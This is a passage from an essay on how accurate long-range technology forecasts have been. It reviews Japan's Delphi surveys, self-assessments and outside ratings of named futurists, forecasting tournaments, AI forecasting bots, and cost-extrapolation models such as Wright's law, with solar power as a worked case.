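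The fifth survey's most impressive successes show how leniently assessors could apply the label "partially realized". Yokoo lists thirteen topics that arrived more than five years before the experts expected, all of them marked as only partially realized. One was that scientists would clarify the mechanism of individual ageing and apply the knowledge to anti-ageing therapy. Another was that human efforts would help to balance the earth's heat budget. Work on both had advanced by 2009, but the earth was still accumulating heat. A stricter assessor would have marked the heat topic as unrealized, which would have removed it from the list.

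The 70% also doesn't measure how accurately the experts predicted timing. Yokoo did not compare predicted with actual years, because the actual year was sometimes hard to establish. A forecast of 1985 for a technology that arrived in 2008 therefore counts as a success. It would fail the tests that Fye and Mullins used, so their much lower figures are not evidence that Japan's experts were better.

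The results by field partly match those of other reviews. Information and communication technology had a high share of fully realized forecasts, while transport and energy did poorly. Environment, security and health scored well only when partly realized forecasts were also counted.

Some topics failed because a different technology met the same need. The fifth survey's respondents expected an international network of ISDN, a digital telephone standard, to cover almost every country by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary. Yet Yokoo notes that all five surveys included services people now get online, such as booking hotels or buying goods, without mentioning the internet. The first survey's respondents expected a worldwide reservation network in 1980. The experts often had a better idea of what people would want to do than of which system would let them do it.

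### Errors in both directions

Experts repeatedly pushed back their forecasts for preventing cancer metastasis, the spread of a tumour to other parts of the body. In 1977 they expected practical techniques by 1993. In the next three surveys the expected date moved to around 2000, then to a few years after that, then to 2007 or 2011. In the ninth survey, published in 2010, experts expected a preventive drug to be developed in 2023 and to be in general clinical use in 2032. Over those 33 years the expected wait stayed between roughly 13 and 22 years.

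Three of these surveys gave two dates because the topic appeared in both the medicine and the life science sections. The pairs were 1999 and 2003, 2002 and 2005, and 2007 and 2011, and none of these dates was close to correct. The two groups in each survey answered much the same question, but their medians were three or four years apart, which is more than a date usually shifts in the second round.

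By contrast, the experts were too pessimistic about cloning. In the sixth survey, they expected the cloning of livestock from somatic cells, the ordinary cells of the body, to be possible in 2015. They answered just before February 1997, when scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep this way, so the forecast was 18 years too late. The first survey, in 1971, had come closer. Its experts gave the year 2000 for a similar technique in laboratory animals, so another 25 years of research seems to have made their successors more pessimistic.

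Yokoo attributes the late forecast for cloning to the use of the median, which can hide the opinions of a far-sighted minority. That may be part of the reason, but it is unclear how many respondents expected cloning sooner. A panel also can't report what none of its members know, and the few people who knew about Dolly before the announcement had little reason to disclose it in a Japanese survey.

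Cloning was an extreme case of a common error in biology forecasts. The fifth survey contained 46 life science topics that the experts expected after 2010, and the assessors judged 29 of them at least partly realized by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two of the topics expected after 2010 had been realized by then. Even if the assessors marked generously, the experts seem to have been too cautious about biology as a whole, though too hopeful about metastasis. Adding a fixed number of years to every expert date would therefore correct some forecasts and make others worse.

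### Which topics reach the list

Experts can't predict when a technology will arrive if it isn't on the survey's list of topics, so choosing the topics is itself a forecast of which developments will be worth asking about. *Changes in science and technology forecasts seen through a Delphi survey search on generative AI and artificial intelligence* (Kishimoto and Tomizawa, 2025) counts the topics that mention AI in each survey since the fourth. There were 13 in 1987, 14 in 1992, 10 in 1997, 5 in 2001, 1 in 2005 and none in 2010. The number then rose to 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025.

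The 2005 survey had only one AI topic, a chip that could understand emotions, and the 2010 survey had none. Kishimoto and Tomizawa date the start of the latest AI boom to about 2010, so the panels dropped the subject just before it became important. They think the panels were following the booms. The 1987 topics date from the early 1980s, during an earlier boom, and the number of AI topics recovered in 2015, after the latest one had begun.

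The count depends on the words "AI" and "artificial intelligence", so it would miss a topic on machine translation that used neither. The size of the list also varied, but not by enough to explain the pattern, since AI topics made up about 1.2% of the list in 1987 and 5.3% in 2025. Some ideas disappeared and came back. A workstation that could do a secretary's work was on the lists of 1987 and 1992, and a system to replace secretarial work appeared in 2019.

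The experts' ratings of importance also change in response to events. In 2019 they gave a score of 1.00 out of 2 to a very light sensor that could quickly detect infectious disease, even inside an aircraft. When NISTEP repeated the questions in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the score rose to 1.44 and the sensor ranked sixth, according to the science journalist Tadamichi Koiwai in *A forecast of society in 2050*. The higher score was a reasonable response to the pandemic, but it would have been more useful as a forecast in 2019.

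### The twelfth survey and the dates now due

In its latest survey, NISTEP tried to identify new subjects sooner. *The 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (Kurogi, 2025) describes a three-year project in which NISTEP searched for early signs of change, asked what futures people wanted, ran the Delphi survey, and wrote scenarios of Japanese society. The search drew on more than 2,300 answers from experts about technologies they were watching. In later rounds of the search, respondents separately listed technologies that would matter greatly if they worked but whose feasibility was still unknown, which allowed NISTEP to record speculative ideas before anyone could estimate a date for them.

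The Delphi part covered 836 topics in eight fields and looked ahead to 2055. NISTEP (2024) scheduled the first round for June and July 2024 and the second for August and September, and invited only first-round respondents to the second. More than 4,700 experts took part. NISTEP published the results in May 2025 and a general report on the whole project in March 2026. The experts rated reusing more of the resources that go into making batteries as the most important topic, followed by managing urban floods and warning of failing river embankments. These ratings describe Japan's priorities and do not measure how likely each advance is.

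Judging the surveys on accuracy alone may be unfair. Cuhls (2016) describes such foresight as a way for people with a stake in science and technology to communicate, and a survey could help them agree on priorities even if its predicted dates were inaccurate. But officials also use the results as forecasts. A 2026 handout from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reproduces slides from the twelfth survey under a heading about the outlook for technological progress.

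For ten-year forecasts, the tenth survey is now more useful, because many of its dates have passed. Experts answered the first round in 2014 and could give dates up to 2050. Their median date for technical realization was 2025 or earlier for 865 of the 931 topics with a date (93%). For use in society, it was 2025 or earlier for 495 topics (53%). The survey therefore contains hundreds of forecasts made about ten years ahead.

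Scoring the forecasts would require tighter definitions than those in the questionnaire. "Technical realization" could mean that researchers had explained a principle, or that success in the laboratory was in sight. "Use in society" could mean that a product was available or that it had spread. An assessor would have to choose one meaning for each topic before looking up what happened.

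## Individual forecasters and forecasting tournaments

A Delphi survey usually reports only a group's median, so it can't show whether some people forecast much better than others. That comparison requires forecasts that can be traced to individuals. Famous futurists have published many forecasts in books and essays, mostly without probabilities. Participants in forecasting tournaments give probabilities, but few tournaments began long enough ago to test ten-year forecasts.

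### Ray Kurzweil's 86%

The inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his forecasts on exponential trends in information technology. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, written in the 1990s, describes the world he expected in 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The 78% that Hines mentions includes only the entirely correct predictions, and adding the "essentially correct" ones raises it to 86%.

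Kurzweil's label "essentially correct" includes predictions about technologies that were still a few years away at the end of 2009. He defends this by saying that he had made predictions for decades, not for single years. He also reads his own wording generously. He counts his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" as correct, partly because people carried devices in their shirt pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. The number of predictions also varies. In a self-assessment that appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he counted 108 in the same book and thought 102 of them (94%) were entirely or essentially correct.

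Other people have rated Kurzweil's forecasts much lower than he did. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided his forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, which volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong's own volunteers gave 42% of their ratings as "true" or "weakly true" and 46% as "false" or "weakly false". For a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own accuracy.

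These percentages depend on how the assessor divides the text into statements. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true. The two statements together score 50%, although the only bold one was wrong.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the forecasts for 2019, which 34 volunteers rated. According to Slashdot, 12% of the ratings were "true", another 12% "weakly true" and 52% "false". The share rated at least weakly true fell from 42% for forecasts about ten years ahead to 24% for those about twenty years ahead, but different volunteers rated the two sets, and the later forecasts may have been bolder. Still, comparisons of one person's forecasts for two dates in the same book are rare.

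The software engineer Dan Luu gave Kurzweil the lowest mark, about 7%, judging four of 59 predictions correct as written. Luu took the predictions from a Wikipedia list that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86%. The list includes predictions for several dates, so the 7% and the 86% cover different sets of predictions.

Luu was also much stricter. Kurzweil credits himself with predicting telephones that translate speech, because smartphone apps that did so were popular by December 2009. Luu marked a similar prediction wrong because in 2010 the translations were still close to useless for two people trying to hold a conversation.

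Armstrong's 30–42% is the most useful of these figures for judging ten-year forecasts, because the volunteers were rating someone else's forecasts, all for the same date. It is also close to the range of a third to two-fifths that Fye and Mullins found for dated forecasts ten years ahead, although they used a different test.

### Three science-fiction writers

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), by Holden Karnofsky, reports on the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had asked the research group Arb Research to score them. He wanted people who had thought about future technology but were famous for something other than accurate forecasts. He found the three names by searching for science fiction's "Big Three", a phrase he vaguely remembered.

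Arb's researchers collected about a third of the three writers' nonfiction and ignored the fiction. They marked each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to extrapolate from). Karnofsky's totals cover predictions for 30 or more years ahead. Most had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

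| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without ambiguous cases and near misses | Hit rate if those count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The gap between the writers was wider on hard predictions. Of the unambiguous predictions that Arb rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read passages from books. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

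Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad, and called their overall record "fine". He concedes this is a judgement call, since there is no benchmark for how many such predictions a thoughtful person should get right. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post based on informal reading of old predictions, also rates futurists well on what would become feasible but finds them often too optimistic about when. If so, a futurist could be right about most technologies and still do badly at forecasting ten years ahead. Arb's scoring is a weak test of timing because so few of the predictions had dates.

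### Where Luu and Karnofsky disagree

Luu thinks Karnofsky gives the three writers too much credit, partly because he leaves out near misses, which Luu would count as wrong. Luu also objects to the vague claims that Arb accepted. One passage Arb marked right says that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full. Another consists of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Luu would have refused to rate either. But Luu accepts that the novelists would still be clearly ahead of the professional futurists in Luu's own review even if near misses counted against them.

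That review began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Among those whose predictions were specific enough to score, nobody got more than about 10% right. The two samples are hard to compare because some of the novelists' successes were cautious statements, such as Heinlein's prediction that there would be no time travel.

Luu then looked for people with better records. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 4.5 out of nine on predictions that mostly looked five to ten years ahead, and the economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets. Luu chose these people from memory and admits this could bias the comparison. Caplan's record also comes largely from choosing easy questions, since he usually bets against other people's extravagant claims.

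They also disagree about how much to trust careful reasoning. Karnofsky regards the novelists' predictions as casual guesses and expects more from researchers who spend thousands of hours on a question, consider counterarguments and train themselves in calibration. The forecasts he has in mind are about transformative AI, and they support his argument that this could be the most important century in human history. Luu replies that stating a probability adds little unless the forecaster understands the subject in depth. In one model that Karnofsky used, the probability of transformative AI ranged from 34% to 88%, depending mainly on the rate at which computing became cheaper. Luu thinks the model's author guessed that rate.

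Knowledge and effort probably help, but neither Luu nor Karnofsky has shown that they help at long range. Luu examined the knowledge of people already known to have succeeded, and most of the careful forecasts Karnofsky trusts are not yet due. A better test would be to ask specialists and non-specialists for probabilities on the same questions and compare their accuracy once the outcomes are known.

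### Probabilities scored after 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began such a test in 1988. His 2015 book with Dan Gardner, *Superforecasting*, said there was no evidence that anyone could forecast geopolitical or economic events ten years ahead, apart from obvious predictions and occasional lucky guesses. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) has since reported a partial exception.

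In 1988, 13 forecasters, including four nuclear specialists, considered 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries. They estimated the probability that each would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In another exercise in 1997, 34 forecasters, including 11 specialists, answered the same question about 21 candidates. They also answered 40 questions about whether secession, war or negotiation would change particular borders. Nine of them counted as specialists on that subject.

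India and Pakistan held the relevant nuclear tests in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. In nine of the 40 border questions, the border changed within 25 years. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate columns show the score for always forecasting the base rate, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
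|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists' advantage was mostly in distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. At ten years, they gave an average probability of 62% to the events that happened and 4% to those that did not, compared with 44% and 6% for the other forecasters. Border specialists had no such advantage. They gave an average probability of 37% to the border changes that happened within ten years, compared with 46% for non-specialists.

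Forecasting error grew about 2.5 times as fast for questions about borders as for questions about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy lasts longer where specialists start with an advantage. They add that the engineering behind a bomb follows better-defined principles than the politics of secession. Their explanation is plausible, but two subjects are too few to establish it.

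Some of the growth in error also comes from the questions. Only 10% of the borders changed within five years, against 23% within 25, and Brier scores tend to get worse as outcomes become more evenly split. Comparing the forecasters with a forecast that simply uses the base rate allows for this. On borders, their error was about a third lower than that forecast's at both five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. Their skill seems to have held up well to ten years and faded later.

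The evidence is still thin. The nuclear result depends on just three countries, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each candidate. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all their answers were zero. The specialists were also self-described.

Forecasts of slow political changes are an imperfect guide to forecasting scientific discoveries, partly because Tetlock and colleagues chose questions on which forecasters had a fair chance. They wanted events that were uncommon but had happened before, and admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Forecasters in 1988 knew that a nuclear bomb was possible, and a specialist could list the countries with active weapons programmes. But someone forecasting a new theory of physics may not know whether there is a theory to find, who will find it or what it will look like.

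The nuclear questions more closely resemble questions about large engineering projects, where the principle is known and outsiders can watch the work. A specialist might therefore be good at judging whether a planned machine will be running in ten years, but have little advantage in predicting what researchers will discover with it.

### Experts and superforecasters since 2022

*Superforecasters* are people with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions about the next year or so. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most earned the title in earlier tournaments and the rest on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. It also cites evidence that they stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. This shows that their success was not just luck, but it is weak evidence of how well they forecast ten years ahead.

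In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, compared superforecasters with subject experts. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts could revise their forecasts until 31 October. The questions covered long-term threats to humanity and nearer-term developments in energy, weapons and AI.

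By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

On technology, both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. The experts came closer, but their Brier score, a measure of error, was still 0.84, against 0.95 for the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable power stayed more expensive than both groups had expected, and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air grew more slowly than they had forecast.

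These results cover less than three years, so they can't show which group to trust on ten-year forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic on the longer-term questions, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

The institute now also surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. *Introducing LEAP*, its report introducing the panel, originally treated the answers to one question as probabilities of the outcome itself, although the question had asked people to predict the panel's later judgement. The institute corrected the report after a critic pointed out the problem.

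The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median superforecaster gave this an 80% probability and, assuming it comes this century, a median year of 2047. Experts gave a similar probability and a median year of 2050.

Superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did on a narrower question, the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and tests how often AI completes tasks of that length. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. All three groups expected AI to manage tasks of three to four hours at that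 success rate at the end of 2026.

These answers don't show that either group can forecast AI well. The superforecasters had been further off about the mathematics olympiad, so their shorter timeline for software may be a sensible correction or an overreaction to recent progress. We can't tell which until the outcomes are known.

### AI forecasters

AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The forecasting contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before.

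In a separate comparison, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August, Ben Wilson reported in December 2026 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

The comparison was fair because people and machines faced the same questions, but it can't show whether AI is good at forecasting ten years ahead. Over a few months, a forecaster can do well by following the news closely, knowing how often similar events happen, and noticing when a process takes longer than the time left. But a scientific breakthrough ten years away may depend on an experiment that nobody has designed yet.

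Testing current systems on old questions would be quicker than waiting for new ones to resolve, but it is unreliable. A model asked in 2026 to forecast the years since 2016 may have learned the answers during training. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this reason for distrusting claims that AI matches superforecasters on resolved questions, since many of the researchers who made those claims admit to problems with leaked information. If an AI system makes a ten-year forecast today, the answers cannot have leaked, but nobody can score the forecast until 2036.

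## Extrapolating trends and how the error grows

Researchers can test a trend forecast without waiting ten years. They fit a formula to the data up to some past year, forecast the years after it and compare the forecasts with what happened. This procedure, known as *hindcasting*, avoids the leaked answers that affect AI models, because the formula uses only the numbers the researchers give it. But it requires years of past measurements, so most of this research concerns the cost of products already on sale.

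### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now also use the term *Moore's law* for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year. *Wright's law*, from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft, relates cost to experience instead of time. Each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, cuts the unit cost by the same percentage. Economists also call this an *experience curve*. If the cut is 20% and the thousandth aircraft costs $100,000, the two-thousandth costs $80,000 and the four-thousandth $64,000.

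The choice between the laws matters for policy. A government can bring costs down sooner by buying more if production itself causes the savings, but no one can change how fast they fall if costs depend only on time.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared these two laws and four variants on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and beer. The records ran for 10 to 39 years. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

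In 1979, Sahal had suggested a reason for such a near tie. If cumulative production grows by a steady percentage each year, it doubles at regular intervals, so a cost that falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling also falls by a fixed percentage each year. Nagy and colleagues found roughly this kind of growth for almost every technology. For solar panels, for example, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) found in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that the natural logarithm of cost fell by an average of 0.121 a year while that of cumulative production rose by 0.318. The ratio of the two is 0.38, and 2 to the power of −0.38 is 0.77, so the cost fell by about 23% with each doubling.

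Lafond and colleagues also tested both laws on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they supplied it with the true figures for future production, which no forecaster would have had. For a forecast about a particular year, Moore's law is therefore simpler and nearly as accurate, as long as production keeps growing steadily.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a forecast with a margin of error. They work with the natural logarithm of cost, because a steady percentage fall then becomes a straight line. In the simplest version of their model, this logarithm, y, follows a *random walk with drift*:

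y next year = y this year + μ + n

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, which is negative if the cost is falling. The noise, n, is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. Each shock has a permanent effect. If a silicon shortage raises the price this year, next year's change starts from the higher price, whereas a forecaster using an ordinary trend line would expect the price to return to the line.

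The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, then extends it t years ahead. The variance of the forecast, meaning its expected squared error, is:

K² × (t + t²/m)

The t term comes from future shocks. Each one adds K² to the variance, so t independent shocks add tK². The t²/m term comes from uncertainty about the drift. An average of m past changes has a variance of K²/m, and extending it t years ahead multiplies the error by t and the variance by t². The formula adds the two terms because past shocks are independent of future ones. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record.

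Suppose the logarithm of a technology's cost has fallen by an average of 0.10 a year for 20 years (about 9.5% a year), with noise K = 0.15. Farmer and Lafond estimated the same drift and noise for solar panels from 33 years of data. The central forecast for ten years ahead is a fall of 1.0 in the logarithm, which leaves the cost at 37% of today's. The variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 5) = 0.34, so the standard deviation is 0.58. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations, or 1.14, on either side in logarithms, which corresponds to about 12% to 115% of today's cost.

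Even after two decades of decline, the range includes a cost slightly higher than today's. But the model gives only about a 4% chance of any increase and about a 70% chance that the cost will at least halve.

### What the hindcasts found

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They based each forecast on six years of data, or five yearly changes, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

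The model matched the errors much better once Farmer and Lafond allowed successive shocks to be correlated, so that one unusually good year tends to follow another. Some improvement was to be expected, because they chose the strength of the correlation to fit the errors. They chose 0.63 on the model's scale, while their direct estimates for individual technologies averaged only about 0.25. Still, that single value matched the errors well at nearly every horizon from one to 20 years, which wasn't guaranteed.

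The table shows the results of both versions of the model for the example above, assuming K is known. Estimating K would widen the ranges a little further.

| Years ahead | Central forecast, as a share of today's cost | 95% range, independent shocks | 95% range, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 29–126% | 23–159% |
| 10 | 37% | 12–115% | 8–169% |
| 20 | 14% | 2–87% | 1–168% |

With correlated shocks, the chance that the cost will be higher in ten years than today rises from about 4% to 10%. Anyone using the simple formula for a real decision should therefore widen its range.

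The hindcasts probably overstate how well the method works, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether its cost had fallen, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. The 13 technologies they left out include crude oil, which showed no downward trend, and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Someone who had expected nuclear power to get cheaper like other new technologies would have made a large error that doesn't appear in the results.

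### Experts and models on the same questions

Mullins's finding that trend forecasts succeeded more often than expert opinion was hard to interpret because the two kinds of forecast covered different subjects. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made a fairer comparison in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They checked experts' forecasts of energy costs against actual costs in 2019, and did the same for forecasts they made from versions of Moore's and Wright's laws using only earlier data. The comparison covered six technologies, which CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists as nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to make hydrogen.

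The models forecast costs better than the experts did. The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the actual cost nine times in ten, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The experts seem to have been overconfident, and may still be, since their ranges for 2030 are also generally narrower than the models'.

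Both methods produced median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by government policies and social and market forces. If so, the six results are not independent, and the models' advantage might be smaller in another decade or industry. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre, also warns against assuming that models will usually do better, because the comparison covered so few technologies and at most ten years.

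Experts may hesitate to forecast a steep fall in costs even when the trend supports it. The researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% drop in ten years, although solar costs had already fallen that fast. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

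### Solar power since 2015

Forecasters have also underestimated how much solar power the world would install. Hannam (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, reports on a new book about repeated underestimates by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) says that many cost forecasts used in energy planning also remain too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

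Extending the growth trend would not have solved the problem. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond compared an IEA scenario, in which solar panels would generate 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, with their own rough extrapolation, in which solar would supply 20% of all energy consumption by 2027. By 2025 solar supplied just under 9% of electricity, which is only part of energy consumption, so the extrapolation is almost certainly far too high. The IEA's scenario looks much too low. Solar output grew by 600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Four more years of such growth would bring solar to about 16% of the electricity the world generated in 2025, although total demand is also growing.

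The IEA now expects yearly solar installations worldwide to stay roughly level with the 605 gigawatts added in 2025. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that the agency's two main scenarios average 540 and 650 gigawatts a year. In November 2026 the IEA forecast 3,600 gigawatts of additions from 2026 to 2031, or about 600 a year if both end years count (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). The agency's forecasting record suggests this may be too low, but growth may be slowing. Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* describes a fall in total renewable capacity additions this year.

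If installations do level off, Moore's and Wright's laws will no longer give similar cost forecasts. The world had about 2,800 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2025, according to another TaiyangNews report, and the IEA's forecast would raise that to about 6,400 by the end of 2031. If we take installed capacity as a rough measure of cumulative production and use the rate that Lafond and colleagues estimated, Wright's law predicts that panels in 2031 will cost 73% of what they cost in 2025, while Moore's law predicts 48%.

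It is unclear which forecast to prefer. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of uneven growth in production to distinguish between the two laws. Lafond and colleagues add that the link between production and cost does not prove that production lowers cost, since lower prices also lead people to buy more. A forecaster who uses Wright's law must also forecast production, which has been hard to do accurately for solar power.

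### Where extrapolation fails

A forecaster can't extrapolate the cost of something that nobody has invented. Bell Labs demonstrated its solar cell in 1954, and the earliest price that Farmer and Lafond give for solar panels is from 1956, so a forecaster in 1944 would have had no price trend to extend. A forecaster also can't use a cost curve to predict the "solving" of high-energy physics in Altman's essay, because a theory has no unit cost and physicists do not produce more of it each year.

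Forecasters have too little data even for many technologies that already exist. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a partial remedy by Sievert and colleagues, who ask experts to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs customising. They then estimate its rate of improvement from older technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the estimated cost ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs. This is encouraging, but all three had succeeded well enough to leave a record. The result also depends on assumptions about how learning spreads. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) found that equally defensible assumptions about electrolysis gave materially different cost forecasts, even with the same rate of learning.

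A trend also doesn't show what level of performance a new use requires. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, which examines the record of MIT's *Technology Review*, suggests that watching rates of improvement might help people predict breakthrough technologies. Forecasters can extend the trend in how many neurons researchers can record at once, for example, but they would still need to know how many a useful brain-computer interface requires.

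When the threshold is known, the formula can give a probability of reaching it, although the date remains uncertain. In the worked example, suppose a new market opens once the cost has halved. The central forecast reaches that point in about seven years. With independent shocks, the chance that the cost will be at or below half of today's is 50% at seven years, 70% at ten and 85% at 15. Nagy and colleagues faced a similar uncertainty when they used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of household solar electricity in 2030. They expected 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, with an error range of 0.4 to 11 cents. Coal power cost about 5 cents, so the forecast favoured solar, but the range extended to more than twice the price of coal.

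Trends can also end. The cost of building coal plants fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980. Coal power also can't cost less than the coal it burns, however cheap the plants are to build. The hindcasts include some such reversals, so the error formula allows for ordinary ones, but it can't identify a physical limit that the technology hasn't reached yet. A long run of progress is not a reason to expect an immediate halt, either. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts for the next four years fell within their predicted ranges.

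The technologies with long records are mostly successful ones. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of cost and production data, which excluded anything manufacturers had abandoned sooner. Lafond and colleagues warn that their sample is probably strongly biased because it came from experience curves that earlier researchers chose to publish. The error formula therefore gives a cost range for a product that stays in production. For a new technology, a forecaster also has to estimate the chance that nobody will be making it in ten years.

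## Estimating when a discovery will come

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that we cannot predict today what we shall know only tomorrow. He made the point in *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against historicist theories, such as Marxism, that claim to foresee the course of history. Its preface condenses the argument to five steps, which *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”* reproduces. The first two are that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and that no rational or scientific method can predict that growth. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, that a theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics is impossible, and that historicism therefore fails.

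Popper's argument rests almost entirely on the premise that no method can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could state a future theory in full would already have it. This is a convincing reason to doubt forecasts of a discovery's content, but a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts of its date. In 1990 nobody could have written out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, yet a mathematician could sensibly have estimated the probability that someone would find one by 2000. A physicist can likewise estimate the chance of "solving high-energy physics" by 2035 without knowing the solution. Popper's argument is much stronger against forecasts of discoveries that nobody can yet describe.

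### A formula for the wait

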